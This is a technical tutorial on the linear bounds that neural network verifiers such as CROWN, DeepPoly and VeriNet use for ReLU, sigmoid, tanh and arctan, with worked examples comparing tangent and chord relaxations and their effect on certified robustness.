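# Linear bounds for activations and operations that are not piecewise linear

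## What a linear bound is and how a verifier uses it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a specified set. The usual test case is an image classifier. Given an image that the network labels correctly, the verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel can change by a small amount. There are too many possible altered images to check one by one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives a count of 2^784 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, even if each pixel can take only two values.

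Many verifiers therefore work with the whole set of inputs at once and use linear bounds to describe what can happen inside the network. These are a lower and an upper linear function (constant terms are allowed) that enclose an operation over a given range. CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues, established the method in its present form. The two systems use the same relaxations for ReLU, the function max(0, x), and so reach the same bounds, but they use different linear functions for sigmoid and tanh. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) treats them as equivalent, which is therefore right for ReLU but not for sigmoid or tanh.

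### The verification problem

Let $f$ be a classifier with one output score per class, and let $c$ be the correct class for an input $x_0$. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the worst-case margin as

$$h(x) = \min_{i \neq c}\,\bigl(f_c(x) - f_i(x)\bigr)$$

and the task as a proof that $h(x) > 0$ for every $x$ whose coordinates each lie within $\epsilon$ of those of $x_0$. The largest $\epsilon$ for which a verifier finds such a proof is the certified radius.

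Computing the exact minimum of $h$ is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, the property holds, but a zero or negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

The affine layers (multiply by weights, add a bias) cause no trouble. A composition of affine functions is affine, and anyone can read the minimum of an affine function over a box off its coefficients. All the difficulty sits in the nonlinear operations between them. A verifier replaces each such operation $\sigma$ by two lines,

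$$\alpha_L x + \beta_L \;\le\; \sigma(x) \;\le\; \alpha_U x + \beta_U \quad \text{for all } x \in [l, u],$$

where the input interval $[l, u]$ provably contains every value that can reach the operation.

The lines are sound if the inequalities hold at every point of $[l, u]$, with no exception. One bad point is enough to make a "proof" worthless, since the network may produce exactly that value. Tightness is a matter of degree: the closer the lines lie to the function, the better the chance that the final number comes out positive. (Lines that are tightest around one neuron need not give the best bound on the network's output, a complication for later.)

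DeepPoly keeps only one line on each side to avoid an exponential number of bounds. Two lower lines would describe ReLU better than one, but if a later neuron adds up $p$ such terms with positive weights, choosing one of the two lines for each term gives $2^p$ lower bounds for the sum. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) notes that with one line per side, a simple substitution procedure reaches the same bound as a linear programming solver under mild conditions, and does so much faster.

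### Back-substitution on two neurons

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use a network small enough to check by hand. The inputs are $x_1 \in [0, 0.6]$ and $x_2 \in [0.1, 0.7]$, a box of radius 0.3 around the point (0.3, 0.4). Two hidden neurons compute

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$

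and the two class scores are $o_0 = y_1 + y_2 + 0.5$ and $o_1 = 2y_1 - y_2 - 1$. The verifier has to show that $o_0$ always exceeds $o_1$.

Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only a smallest and a largest value for each neuron, gives $o_0 \in [0.6, 2.3]$ and $o_1 \in [-1.3, 1.6]$. The ranges overlap, so there is no proof. Now subtract the scores first:

$$o_0 - o_1 = -y_1 + 2y_2 + 1.5.$$

Back-substitution replaces each $y$ by one of its lines, working from the output towards the input. To bound the expression from below, a term with a positive weight takes the lower line. A term with a negative weight takes the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Here $z_1$ lies in [0.1, 1.3] and is never negative, so $y_1 = z_1$ and both of its lines are $z_1$ itself. The term $2y_2$ has a positive weight and takes a lower line, for which $y_2 \ge 0$ will do.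 The result is

$$o_0 - o_1 \;\ge\; -z_1 + 1.5 \;=\; -x_1 - x_2 + 1.5.$$

The last step, concretization, turns this linear function of the input into a number by taking its minimum over the box. It sets each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end and each input with a positive coefficient to its lower end. This gives −0.6 − 0.7 + 1.5 = 0.2, which is positive, so the property is proved. In general, the minimum of a bound $a \cdot x + b$ over a box of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is $a \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j| + b$.

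To be fair to interval arithmetic, the gain in this tiny case comes entirely from subtracting the scores first. Put the intervals for $y_1$ and $y_2$ into the same expression and they also give 0.2. The lines start to pay when one input reaches the result along several paths. Take an upper bound on $o_0$. From above the sign rule is reversed, so both positive terms take their upper lines, and the upper line for $y_2$ is $\tfrac{5}{12} z_2 + \tfrac{3.5}{12}$ (derived below). Substitution gives

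$$o_0 \;\le\; \tfrac{17}{12} x_1 + \tfrac{7}{12} x_2 + \tfrac{9.5}{12} \;\le\; 2.05,$$

against 2.3 from intervals and a true maximum of 1.8. The input $x_2$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two partly cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this and in effect lets $x_2$ be 0.7 in one neuron and 0.1 in the other.

For a deeper network, the verifier alternates the same two steps, substituting affine layers exactly and replacing activations with linear bounds according to the sign rule. If every linear bound is sound, neither step can raise the lower bound, so the final expression in terms of the input is still a lower bound on the margin.

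### The input intervals come first

The line $\tfrac{5}{12} z_2 + \tfrac{3.5}{12}$ depends on the interval [−0.7, 0.5] for $z_2$, so a verifier has to compute a neuron's range before it can draw lines for it. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives each neuron's exact range. In later layers, CROWN and DeepPoly treat each neuron as if it were the network's output and run back-substitution twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper, using the lines already found for earlier layers. The total number of layer-by-layer steps grows with the square of the depth.

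Back-substitution can give a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. In 2019 Singh and colleagues gave an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] in which a neuron in the second hidden layer adds the outputs of two ReLUs. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for this neuron, and back-substitution gives 3. The true maximum is 2.

A loose interval makes every line computed from it looser. If the verifier in the two-neuron example knew only that $z_1$ lies in [−1, 2], which is true but wider than necessary, it could no longer use $y_1 = z_1$. The best upper line for $y_1$ would be $\tfrac{2}{3}(z_1 + 1)$, and the lower bound on the margin would drop from 0.2 to about −0.03. The proof would fail, although neither the network nor the input box has changed. The effect compounds in a deep network because looser lines in one layer give wider intervals in the next. *A Dual Approach to Scalable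 Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), which bounds networks by a different optimization method, likewise found that the quality of its final bound depends crucially on these intermediate intervals.

Because the lines change with the intervals and the intervals change with $\epsilon$, there is no simple formula for the certified radius, the largest $\epsilon$ the verifier can prove. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search. They pick an $\epsilon$, recompute everything from the first layer onwards, then raise $\epsilon$ if the proof succeeds and lower it if it fails.

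### What makes ReLU easy

For ReLU there are three situations.

| Input interval | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| $u \le 0$ (always off) | $0$ | $0$ |
| $l \ge 0$ (always on) | $x$ | $x$ |
| $l < 0 < u$ (unstable) | $\alpha x$, any $\alpha$ in [0, 1] | $\dfrac{u(x - l)}{u - l}$ |

The first two are exact. In the third, the upper line is the chord, the line through the function's values at the ends of the interval, here $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. With $l = -0.7$ and $u = 0.5$, it is the line used above. The lower line's slope $\alpha$ is free, and any value in $[0, 1]$ is sound because $\alpha x \le 0$ when $x$ is negative and $\alpha x \le x$ otherwise.

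Different sound lower lines can give different margin bounds. In the two-neuron example, $\alpha = 0$ for the second neuron gives the margin bound 0.2, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.1, and $\alpha = 1$ gives −0.6, which proves nothing. CROWN takes $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the function. Its predecessor Fast-Lin always made the lower line parallel to the chord. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on a network for handwritten digits and a larger one for small colour photographs, with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN's choice raised the average proven radius by 19 to 26 percent but took roughly twice the computing time. Both methods used the same networks and images, so the gain comes from the slope alone.

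ReLU also has the advantage that splitting an unstable interval at zero makes the function a straight line on each piece, so the relaxation error for that neuron vanishes. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, a finite (though possibly exponential) number of splits removes all of the error. Verifiers that use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ranges and bounds each one, rely heavily on this property.

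Smooth functions such as sigmoid, GELU or the exponential are not straight on any interval of positive width, so linear bounds on them are never exact, before or after a cut. They also have no obvious point at which to cut, so Shi and colleagues search for good ones numerically. For some of these functions, the chord is not always an upper bound.

The maximum of several inputs, which networks use in max-pooling layers, is piecewise linear, like ReLU. Because it has several inputs, its bounds are planes rather than lines. Its pieces meet where two inputs are equal, not at a fixed value of any one input, so splitting one input's interval at zero does not generally make it linear.

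### Convex and concave functions

One rule covers a large part of the smooth case. If a function is convex (curves upward) on $[l, u]$, the chord is a sound upper line, and any tangent, a line that touches the function at one point with the function's slope there, is a sound lower line. For a concave function the two change places. The proof takes two lines. For $x = (1-t)l + tu$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and for any point $d$ in the interval where $f$ has a slope, convexity gives

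$$f(x) \;\le\; (1-t) f(l) + t f(u) \quad \text{(the chord at } x\text{)},$$

$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(d) + f'(d)(x - d) \quad \text{(the tangent at } d\text{)}.$$

The first inequality is the definition of convexity. The second holds because the slope of a convex function never decreases. The function's slope is at least the tangent's to the right of $d$ and at most the tangent's to the left, so the function lies on or above the tangent on both sides. Applying both inequalities to $-f$ gives the concave case.

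For a convex function, the chord is the lowest sound upper line, because any sound upper line must be at least as high as the function at both ends of the interval, and therefore at least as high as the chord between them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) bounds the absolute value from above by a constant, which on [−1, 3] is 3. This bound is sound, but so is the chord $0.5x + 1.5$, which is lower at every point except $x = 3$. The only choice is the tangent point of the lower line. ReLU is also convex, and the lines $\alpha x$ are the ones that touch it at its corner without crossing it.

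### How far off the chord can be

For a twice-differentiable function the error of the chord has a simple limit. If $M$ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on $[l, u]$, and $p$ is the chord, then

$$|f(x) - p(x)| \;\le\; \frac{(u - l)^2}{8}\, M \quad \text{for all } x \in [l, u].$$

To see why, fix a point $x$ strictly between $l$ and $u$ and let

$$g(t) = f(t) - p(t) - K(t - l)(t - u),$$

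choosing $K$ so that $g(x) = 0$. Then $g$ is zero at $l$, at $x$ and at $u$. Between two zeros of a differentiable function its derivative has a zero (Rolle's theorem), so $g'$ has at least two zeros and $g''$ at least one, at some point $\xi$. The chord has no second derivative to contribute, which leaves $f''(\xi) = 2K$, and therefore

$$f(x) - p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)\,(x - l)(x - u).$$

The product $(x-l)(x-u)$ is largest in size at the midpoint, where it equals $(u-l)^2/4$ in absolute value. That gives the formula.

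For $e^x$ on [0, 1], the second derivative is at most $e$, so the limit on the chord's error is about 0.34, while the actual error peaks at about 0.21. Cutting the interval in half divides the factor $(u-l)^2$ by four, and the limits for the two halves fall to about 0.05 and 0.08. For ReLU on an interval of width $w$ centred at zero, the chord's error peaks at $w/4$, so it only halves when the interval shrinks by half around zero. However, a single cut at zero removes the ReLU error completely, which no number of cuts can do for the exponential.

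The formula does not require the function to be convex, but without convexity it bounds only the size of the error, not its sign. The sigmoid, for example, is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On [−2, 2] its chord lies above the curve on the left half and below it on the right, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

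## Bounding sigmoid and tanh with tangents and chords

The chord of the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ does not bound the function on [−2, 2], but on many other intervals it is a valid upper or lower bound. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are all S-shaped, meaning that they increase everywhere and are convex to the left of one inflection point and concave to the right. The inflection point is zero for all three, so the same procedure works for each.

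If the interval lies on one side of zero, the rule for convex or concave functions applies. In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues sorted intervals by the signs of $l$ and $u$ and treated every interval that crosses zero as the difficult case. This is coarser than necessary, because an interval can cross zero and its chord can still be a sound bound.

### Three cases

Later tools compare slopes instead of signs. Let

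$$k = \frac{f(u) - f(l)}{u - l}$$

be the slope of the chord. The curve's own slopes at the two ends then decide everything.

| Condition | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| $f'(u) \ge k$ | chord | tangent in the convex part |
| $f'(l) \ge k$ | tangent in the concave part | chord |
| $f'(l) < k$ and $f'(u) < k$ (mixed case) | tangent in the concave part | tangent in the convex part |

To prove the first row for an interval that crosses zero, let $g$ be the function minus its chord, so that $g$ is zero at both ends. If $f'(u) \ge k$, then $g$ has a non-negative slope at $u$. The slope of $g$ decreases on the concave part, so it is non-negative from 0 to $u$. Since $g$ is zero at $u$, it is at most zero on that part. On the convex part, $g$ is zero at $l$ and at most zero at 0, and a convex function never exceeds the larger of its end values, so $g$ is at most zero there too. The chord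 is therefore an upper bound. If $f'(u) < k$, then $g$ is decreasing when it reaches zero at $u$, so it is positive just before $u$. The chord is below the curve there and is not an upper bound. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, use this exact test in their verifier VeriNet. The second row is the mirror image of the first.

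The slopes at the two ends cannot both be at least $k$, because the chord would then be both an upper and a lower bound, and the function would be a straight line.

For the sigmoid on [−4, 0.5], the chord has slope 0.134, and the curve has slope 0.018 at the left end and 0.235 at the right. Because the chord slope is smaller than the slope at the right end, the chord is a sound upper line even though the interval crosses zero. On [−2, 2], the chord slope is 0.190, which exceeds the slope of 0.105 at both ends, so this is the mixed case.

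### The tangent through an endpoint

When the upper line has to be a tangent, some tangents are sound and some are not. Draw one at a point $d \ge 0$. It lies above the curve on the whole concave part. To the left of zero, the difference between the tangent and the curve is a concave function, so it takes its smallest value at one end of $[l, 0]$. At 0 it is already non-negative. Only the left endpoint remains to be checked, where the tangent has the height

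$$T(d) = f(d) + f'(d)(l - d).$$

The tangent is sound exactly when $T(d) \ge f(l)$.

The derivative of this height is $T'(d) = f''(d)(l - d)$. For $d > 0$ both factors are negative, so the product is positive, and moving the tangent point to the right always lifts the line at $l$. At $d = 0$ the line is too low, because the curve is convex between $l$ and 0 and lies above its tangent there. At $d = u$ the height is $f(u) - f'(u)(u - l)$, which exceeds $f(l)$ because $f'(u) < k$. Somewhere in between there is exactly one point $d^*$ at which the tangent passes through the left endpoint:

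$$f'(d^*) = \frac{f(d^*) - f(l)}{d^* - l}.$$

The tangent at a point in $[0, u]$ is a sound upper line if and only if the point lies in $[d^*, u]$. For the lower line, the sound tangent points run from $l$ up to the negative point whose tangent passes through the right endpoint. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves the same uniqueness from concavity alone, without using a second derivative.

For the sigmoid, write $s = \sigma(l)$ and clear the denominators. The equation becomes

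$$(1 - s)\,e^{d} - s\,e^{-d} + 1 - 2s = d - l.$$

The unknown $d$ appears both inside and outside the exponentials, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, also report that this system has no closed-form solution. It is easy, however, to find the tangent point for a given slope. For a slope $a$ between 0 and 1/4, the sigmoid has that slope at $x = \pm\cosh^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2a} - 1\right)$, with the positive point used for upper lines and the negative one for lower lines. A verifier can therefore compute the tangent directly once the slope is fixed, but there is no closed form for the steepest slope that is still sound.

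### Finding the point by bisection

Because $T$ only increases, we can find the tangent point by bisection. The search interval starts with 0 as its left end, where the tangent is too low, and $u$ as its right end, where the tangent is sound. Each step tests the tangent at the midpoint. If it is sound, the midpoint becomes the new right end; otherwise, it becomes the new left end. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the tangent has to reach $\sigma(-2) = 0.1192$ at the left endpoint.

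| Tangent point tried | Height at −2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | sound |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | too low |
| 0.75 | 0.080 | too low |
| 0.875 | 0.109 | too low |
| 0.9375 | 0.125 | sound |

After five steps, $d^*$ (about 0.917) lies between 0.875 and 0.9375. The procedure must return the right end of this bracket, not the left end or the middle. The tangent at 0.9375, about $0.202x + 0.529$, is sound and barely looser than the best one, but the tangent at 0.875 is unsound because it falls 0.01 below the curve at −2. In exact arithmetic, stopping early loosens the bound slightly but keeps it sound; rounding is a separate problem. Twenty steps narrow the bracket to a width of two millionths.

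VeriNet gets there faster. It starts at $z_0 = u$, computes the slope $m$ of the line from the left endpoint to the current point on the curve, and moves to the point in the concave part where the curve itself has slope $m$. For the sigmoid that point satisfies

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4m}}{2}.$$

On [−2, 2] the sequence runs 2, 1.068, 0.920, 0.917. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that each point lies to the left of the previous one and to the right of $d^*$, so this iteration can also stop at any step with a sound tangent. Chevalier and colleagues instead replace the sigmoid with a quadratic, solve that exactly, and repeat from the new point. All of these methods are fast. In the experiments of *Certified but Private*, finding the tangent points for a network with 1,024 neurons per layer took less than a millisecond.

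Anyone who receives a finished line can check it without repeating the search. The difference between an upper line of slope $a$ and the curve has its minimum either at an end of the interval or at a point where $f'(x) = a$. An S-shaped function of this kind has at most two such points, so four evaluations are enough to check whether the line is sound. *Certified but Private* builds on this test in PANDA, a system that lets a network's owner prove its robustness without revealing the weights. Kern and colleagues use the same points to construct lines. They fix a slope $a$, evaluate $f(x) - ax$ at these points, and take the largest value as the constant term of the upper line.

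### Which tangent to draw

Soundness leaves a whole range of tangent points open, and the tools differ in which one they take.

VeriNet minimizes the area between the line and the curve. When the chord is sound, it is the best upper line, since no sound upper line can lie below it. Otherwise VeriNet tries the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. The area under a straight line over $[l, u]$ equals its height at the midpoint times the width, and a sound upper line can't be lower than the curve there. The midpoint tangent touches the curve at the midpoint, so if it is sound, no other sound upper line has less area. If it is unsound, the best choice is the tangent at $d^*$, the sound point closest to the midpoint. On [−2, 5], which is still a mixed case, the midpoint 1.5 lies to the right of 0.917, so VeriNet uses the midpoint tangent. On [−2, 2] the midpoint is 0, and the tangent there,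 $0.25x + 0.5$, is unsound because its height at −2 is 0, which is well below the curve. According to Kern and colleagues, most methods minimize area in some form.

Whenever the chord is one of the two bounds, DeepCert (Wu and Zhang, 2021, *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*) uses the tangent parallel to the chord as the other. This minimizes the largest vertical gap between the two lines. Let $d$ be the point where the curve is furthest from the chord. Any sound line on the other side of the curve must be at least that far from the chord at $d$, and the parallel tangent is exactly that far from it everywhere. In the mixed case, DeepCert uses the two tangents through the endpoints.

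In NeWise, described in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) require the upper line to equal $f(u)$ at $u$ and the lower line to equal $f(l)$ at $l$, so that neither line leaves the true range of the function. They then minimize the area subject to this requirement. The chord meets the requirement where it is sound. Where it is not a sound upper bound, the upper line must pass through the right endpoint with a slope of at most $f'(u)$, or it would cut below the curve just to the left. The steepest such line, the tangent at $u$, has the least area. For the same reason, the lower line is the tangent at $l$ where the chord is not a sound lower bound.

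RobustVerifier, described in *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019), starts with the tangent at the midpoint, which may not be a sound bound. It bounds the tangent's error over the interval and shifts the line up and down by that error. It also uses the constants $f(l)$ and $f(u)$ as bounds. A linear programming solver can use all four constraints together, while back-substitution with one line per side cannot. The rule is simple and needs no search for a tangent, but it minimizes neither the area nor the output range.

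DeepPoly also avoids the search. On an interval that crosses zero, it gives both lines the smaller of the function's slopes at the two endpoints, and it draws the upper line through the right endpoint and the lower line through the left. These lines are sound because the slope of an S-shaped function on an interval is smallest at one of the endpoints. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) traces the technique to DeepZ, an earlier system. The drawback is that DeepPoly does not use chords on intervals that cross zero, even when they are sound, like the one on [−4, 0.5].

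CROWN, VeriNet, DeepCert and NeWise all use the chord as the upper line on that interval, so they differ only in the lower line. The sigmoid's true minimum there is 0.018.

| Rule | Lower line touches the curve at | Lowest value of the line | Area between the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | −0.25 | −0.485 | 1.13 |
| DeepCert | −1.66 | −0.155 | 0.776 |
| VeriNet | −1.75 | −0.136 | 0.775 |
| NeWise | −4 | 0.018 | 1.18 |

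CROWN gives a loose bound because it treats the interval as mixed and draws its lower line through the right endpoint. That line must be steep to stay below the curve near zero, so four units further left it is far below the sigmoid's range. Wu and Zhang designed their slope comparison to remove this weakness. The parallel tangent and the midpoint tangent are nearly identical here.

### The sigmoid on [−2, 2]

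In the symmetric case, CROWN, VeriNet and DeepCert give the same bounds. Their upper line passes through (−2, 0.1192) with slope $\sigma'(0.917) = 0.2041$, and their lower line is its reflection through (0, 0.5). NeWise and DeepPoly both give the tangents at the two endpoints.

| Pair of lines | Upper | Lower | Area between them | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangents through the endpoints | $0.204x + 0.527$ | $0.204x + 0.473$ | 0.22 | [0.065, 0.935] |
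| Tangents at the endpoints | $0.105x + 0.671$ | $0.105x + 0.329$ | 1.37 | [0.119, 0.881] |

The lines in each pair are parallel, so the area between them is the difference of their constant terms times the width of the interval. With the constant terms taken to one more decimal place, the area is (0.5273 − 0.4727) × 4 = 0.218 for the steep pair and (0.6708 − 0.3292) × 4 = 1.366 for the flat one. The output range runs from the lower line's value at −2 to the upper line's value at 2, which for the steep pair is from 0.4727 − 0.4081 = 0.065 to 0.5273 + 0.4081 = 0.935.

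The steep lines give the wider range, even though they enclose less than a sixth of the area. The sigmoid's true range is [0.119, 0.881], and the steep lines overshoot it by 0.055 at each end, while the flat lines reproduce it exactly. However, the flat lines are looser in the middle and at the far ends. At $x = -2$, where the sigmoid is 0.119, their upper line is at 0.461. They preserve the extremes of the output but lose much of the information about how the output depends on the input. Which of the two matters more varies from network to network.

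If RobustVerifier computes the error range exactly, its shifted tangents on the same interval are $0.25x + 0.619$ and $0.25x + 0.381$. They enclose an area of 0.95. By themselves they allow outputs from −0.119 to 1.119, which is why Lin and colleagues need the two constants.

(The rounded coefficients of the steep pair are, strictly, unsound. At −2 the line $0.204x + 0.527$ has height 0.1190, and the sigmoid is 0.1192. An implementation has to round the upper line up and the lower line down.)

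### Saturation and wide intervals

The sigmoid saturates away from zero, flattening towards 0 on the left and 1 on the right. A single line can't follow a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again, and the fit gets worse as the interval widens.

| Input interval | True range | Range from the steep pair | Area, steep pair | Area, flat pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0.269, 0.731] | [0.260, 0.740] | 0.018 | 0.14 |
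| [−2, 2] | [0.119, 0.881] | [0.065, 0.935] | 0.22 | 1.37 |
| [−5, 5] | [0.007, 0.993] | [−0.259, 1.259] | 2.66 | 9.20 |
| [−10, 10] | [0.000, 1.000] | [−0.479, 1.479] | 9.58 | 19.98 |

Doubling the width of the input interval from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] multiplies the area between the steep lines by twelve. On [−10, 10], the steep lines allow outputs almost half a unit outside the sigmoid's range. The flat lines are nearly horizontal on that interval, at heights close to 0 and 1, so they provide little beyond the known fact that a sigmoid lies between 0 and 1. Chevalier and colleagues note that when the input is unbounded, even their tunable tangents reduce to these uninformative constant bounds.

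A wide input interval alone does not make the bounds loose. On [5, 10], the sigmoid only rises from 0.9933 to 0.99995, and a chord below it and a tangent above it fit to within 0.007. The neurons with loose bounds are those whose input interval extends well into both flat parts of the curve.

Such intervals occur in practice. In one of Chevalier and colleagues' timing trials, the comparison verifier stopped and reported that the input bounds of a sigmoid were too loose. Shi and colleagues found two networks for handwritten digits, one with sigmoid and one with tanh, on which splitting the problem into smaller ranges verified no more images than the initial lines had. They attributed this to initial bounds that were typically too loose on the remaining images.

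### Tanh and arctan

Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$. If $ax + b$ is an upper or lower bound for the sigmoid on $[2l, 2u]$, then $4ax + 2b - 1$ is the same type of bound for tanh on $[l, u]$. For example, the steep pair for the sigmoid on [−2, 2] becomes $0.816x \pm 0.055$ for tanh on [−1, 1]. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, compared with 1/4 for the sigmoid. Tanh also saturates in half the distance, so its bounds are looser on an interval of the same width.

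Arctan has the slope $1/(1 + x^2)$, and its tangent-point equation,

$$\arctan d - \arctan l = \frac{d - l}{1 + d^2},$$

again mixes $d$ with a function of $d$ and calls for bisection. A given slope $a$ belongs to the points $\pm\sqrt{1/a - 1}$. For tanh the corresponding points are $\pm\tanh^{-1}\!\sqrt{1 - a}$. On [−2, 2] all three functions fall under the mixed case, and the tangents through the endpoints give the following ranges.

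| Function | True range on [−2, 2] | Range from the two lines | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | [0.119, 0.881] | [0.065, 0.935] | 14% |
| arctan | [−1.107, 1.107] | [−1.439, 1.439] | 30% |
| tanh | [−0.964, 0.964] | [−1.362, 1.362] | 41% |

Results on whole networks are consistent with this. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports CROWN results for a sigmoid network and a tanh network of similar architecture, both trained on small colour photographs. At the largest perturbation, the average lower bound on the margin was −15.6 for the sigmoid network and −65.8 for the tanh network. The comparison is confounded because the networks have different weights and CROWN tuned its lines for the sigmoid but not for tanh.

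The three-case analysis requires a single inflection point, but the derivative of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2(x)$, has two, at about ±0.66. Verifiers need linear bounds on this derivative when a property involves a network's slope as well as its value. This is the case in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), which bounds tanh on its convex side with the chord and the midpoint tangent but treats the derivative separately. The same problem arises with products such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, which appear in recurrent networks and depend on two inputs.

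## Choosing among sound lines: one neuron or the whole network

For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the steep pair of lines (each passing through one endpoint of the curve and tangent to it elsewhere) encloses much less area than the flat pair (the tangents at the endpoints), but only the flat pair stays within the function's range on that interval. The goal is a tight bound on the network's output, and the lines that look best on one neuron do not always give the tightest.

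### Two kinds of tightness

Neuron-wise tightness measures how tightly a line bounds a single operation, without regard to the rest of the network. The criterion has two versions. VeriNet uses least area alone, and Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) use "neuron-wise tightest" in the same sense in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for the NeWise lines, which have the least area among those that match the function at one end of the interval ($u$ for an upper line, $l$ for a lower one). On [−2, 2], the least-area criterion selects the steep pair of lines and the NeWise criterion selects the flat pair.

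Network-wise tightness judges the lines by the final bounds on the output. Let $B$ be the set of inputs, and let $f_{L,s}$ and $f_{U,s}$ be the linear functions of the input that back-substitution produces as lower and upper bounds for output $s$. Zhang and colleagues call these bounds network-wise tightest if, for every output $s$ and every other linear approximation $(\hat f_L, \hat f_U)$ of the network,

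$$\min_{x \in B} f_{L,s}(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in B} \hat f_{L,s}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{x \in B} f_{U,s}(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B} \hat f_{U,s}(x).$$

A verifier with network-wise tighter bounds can therefore prove every robustness property that it could prove with looser ones, provided it compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class. A verifier that subtracts the scores before bounding them, which usually gives a better margin, should treat the difference as the output $s$.

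### A network on which the smaller area loses

Zhang and colleagues show the conflict on a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons. Their published ranges correspond to a difference between the two class scores of

$$D = 7\,\sigma(z_1) - \sigma(z_2), \qquad z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The network is robust if $D$ is positive for all inputs. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range over [−2, 2], so the same lines are available for both neurons.

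| Lines | Published range of $D$ | Proves robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Steep pair on both neurons | [−0.079, 6.073] | no |
| Flat pair on both neurons | [0.177, 5.817] | yes |
| Optimized for this network | [0.307, 5.693] | yes |

The true range is [0.334, 5.666]. The steep lines enclose the smallest area, and they are the only ones that fail.

The weight signs explain why. For a lower bound on $D$, the term $7\sigma(z_1)$ takes its lower line $a_1 z_1 + b_1$, and the term $-\sigma(z_2)$ takes its upper line $a_2 z_2 + b_2$. Substitution gives

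$$D \;\ge\; (7a_1 - a_2)\,x_1 + (7a_1 + a_2)\,x_2 + 7b_1 - b_2.$$

All the slopes lie between 0.105 and 0.204, so both coefficients are positive and the minimum is at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. There, $z_1 = -2$, the end of its interval, and $z_2 = 0$, the middle of its interval. The bound therefore depends only on the lower line for $z_1$ at −2 and the upper line for $z_2$ at 0. It equals the true minimum of 0.334 minus the errors of the two lines at those points.

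| Lines | Error at $z_1 = -2$, times 7 | Error at $z_2 = 0$ | Lower bound on $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep on both | 0.382 | 0.027 | −0.075 |
| Flat on both | 0 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Flat on $z_1$, steep on $z_2$ | 0 | 0.027 | 0.307 |

The optimized solution is the mixture in the last row, which neither neuron-wise criterion would select, because each criterion treats the two neurons alike. (The exact bounds differ a little from the published −0.079 and 0.177. Coefficients cut off after three decimals account for the difference, and in the case of 0.177 they make the bound slightly too optimistic.)

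If the weight is 1 instead of 7, the steep pair again gives the tighter lower bound. Its bound is −0.463, almost exactly the true minimum of −0.462, while the flat pair gives −0.552. The two pairs give equal bounds at a weight of about 2.6. When one neuron's weight dominates, the worst-case input is close to the one that puts that neuron at its extreme, where the flat lines are exact. When the weights are balanced, no single input pushes every neuron to its worst extreme, so the worst case leaves them further inside their intervals, where the steep lines fit better.

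With arctan, too, looser lower lines can give a tighter output range. In another small network from Zhang and colleagues, with inputs in [−2, −1] and [−1, 0], lower lines closer to the curve give an output range of [−2.614, −1.572], and lower lines further from it give [−2.496, −1.572].

### Twenty networks and no overall winner

To see how often this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran three existing rules on 20 sigmoid networks with ordinary mixed-sign weights, using 100 images for each. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, while RobustVerifier came last on all 20. Neither VeriNet nor DeepCert was reliably better, but the difference between them was never more than about 3 percent.

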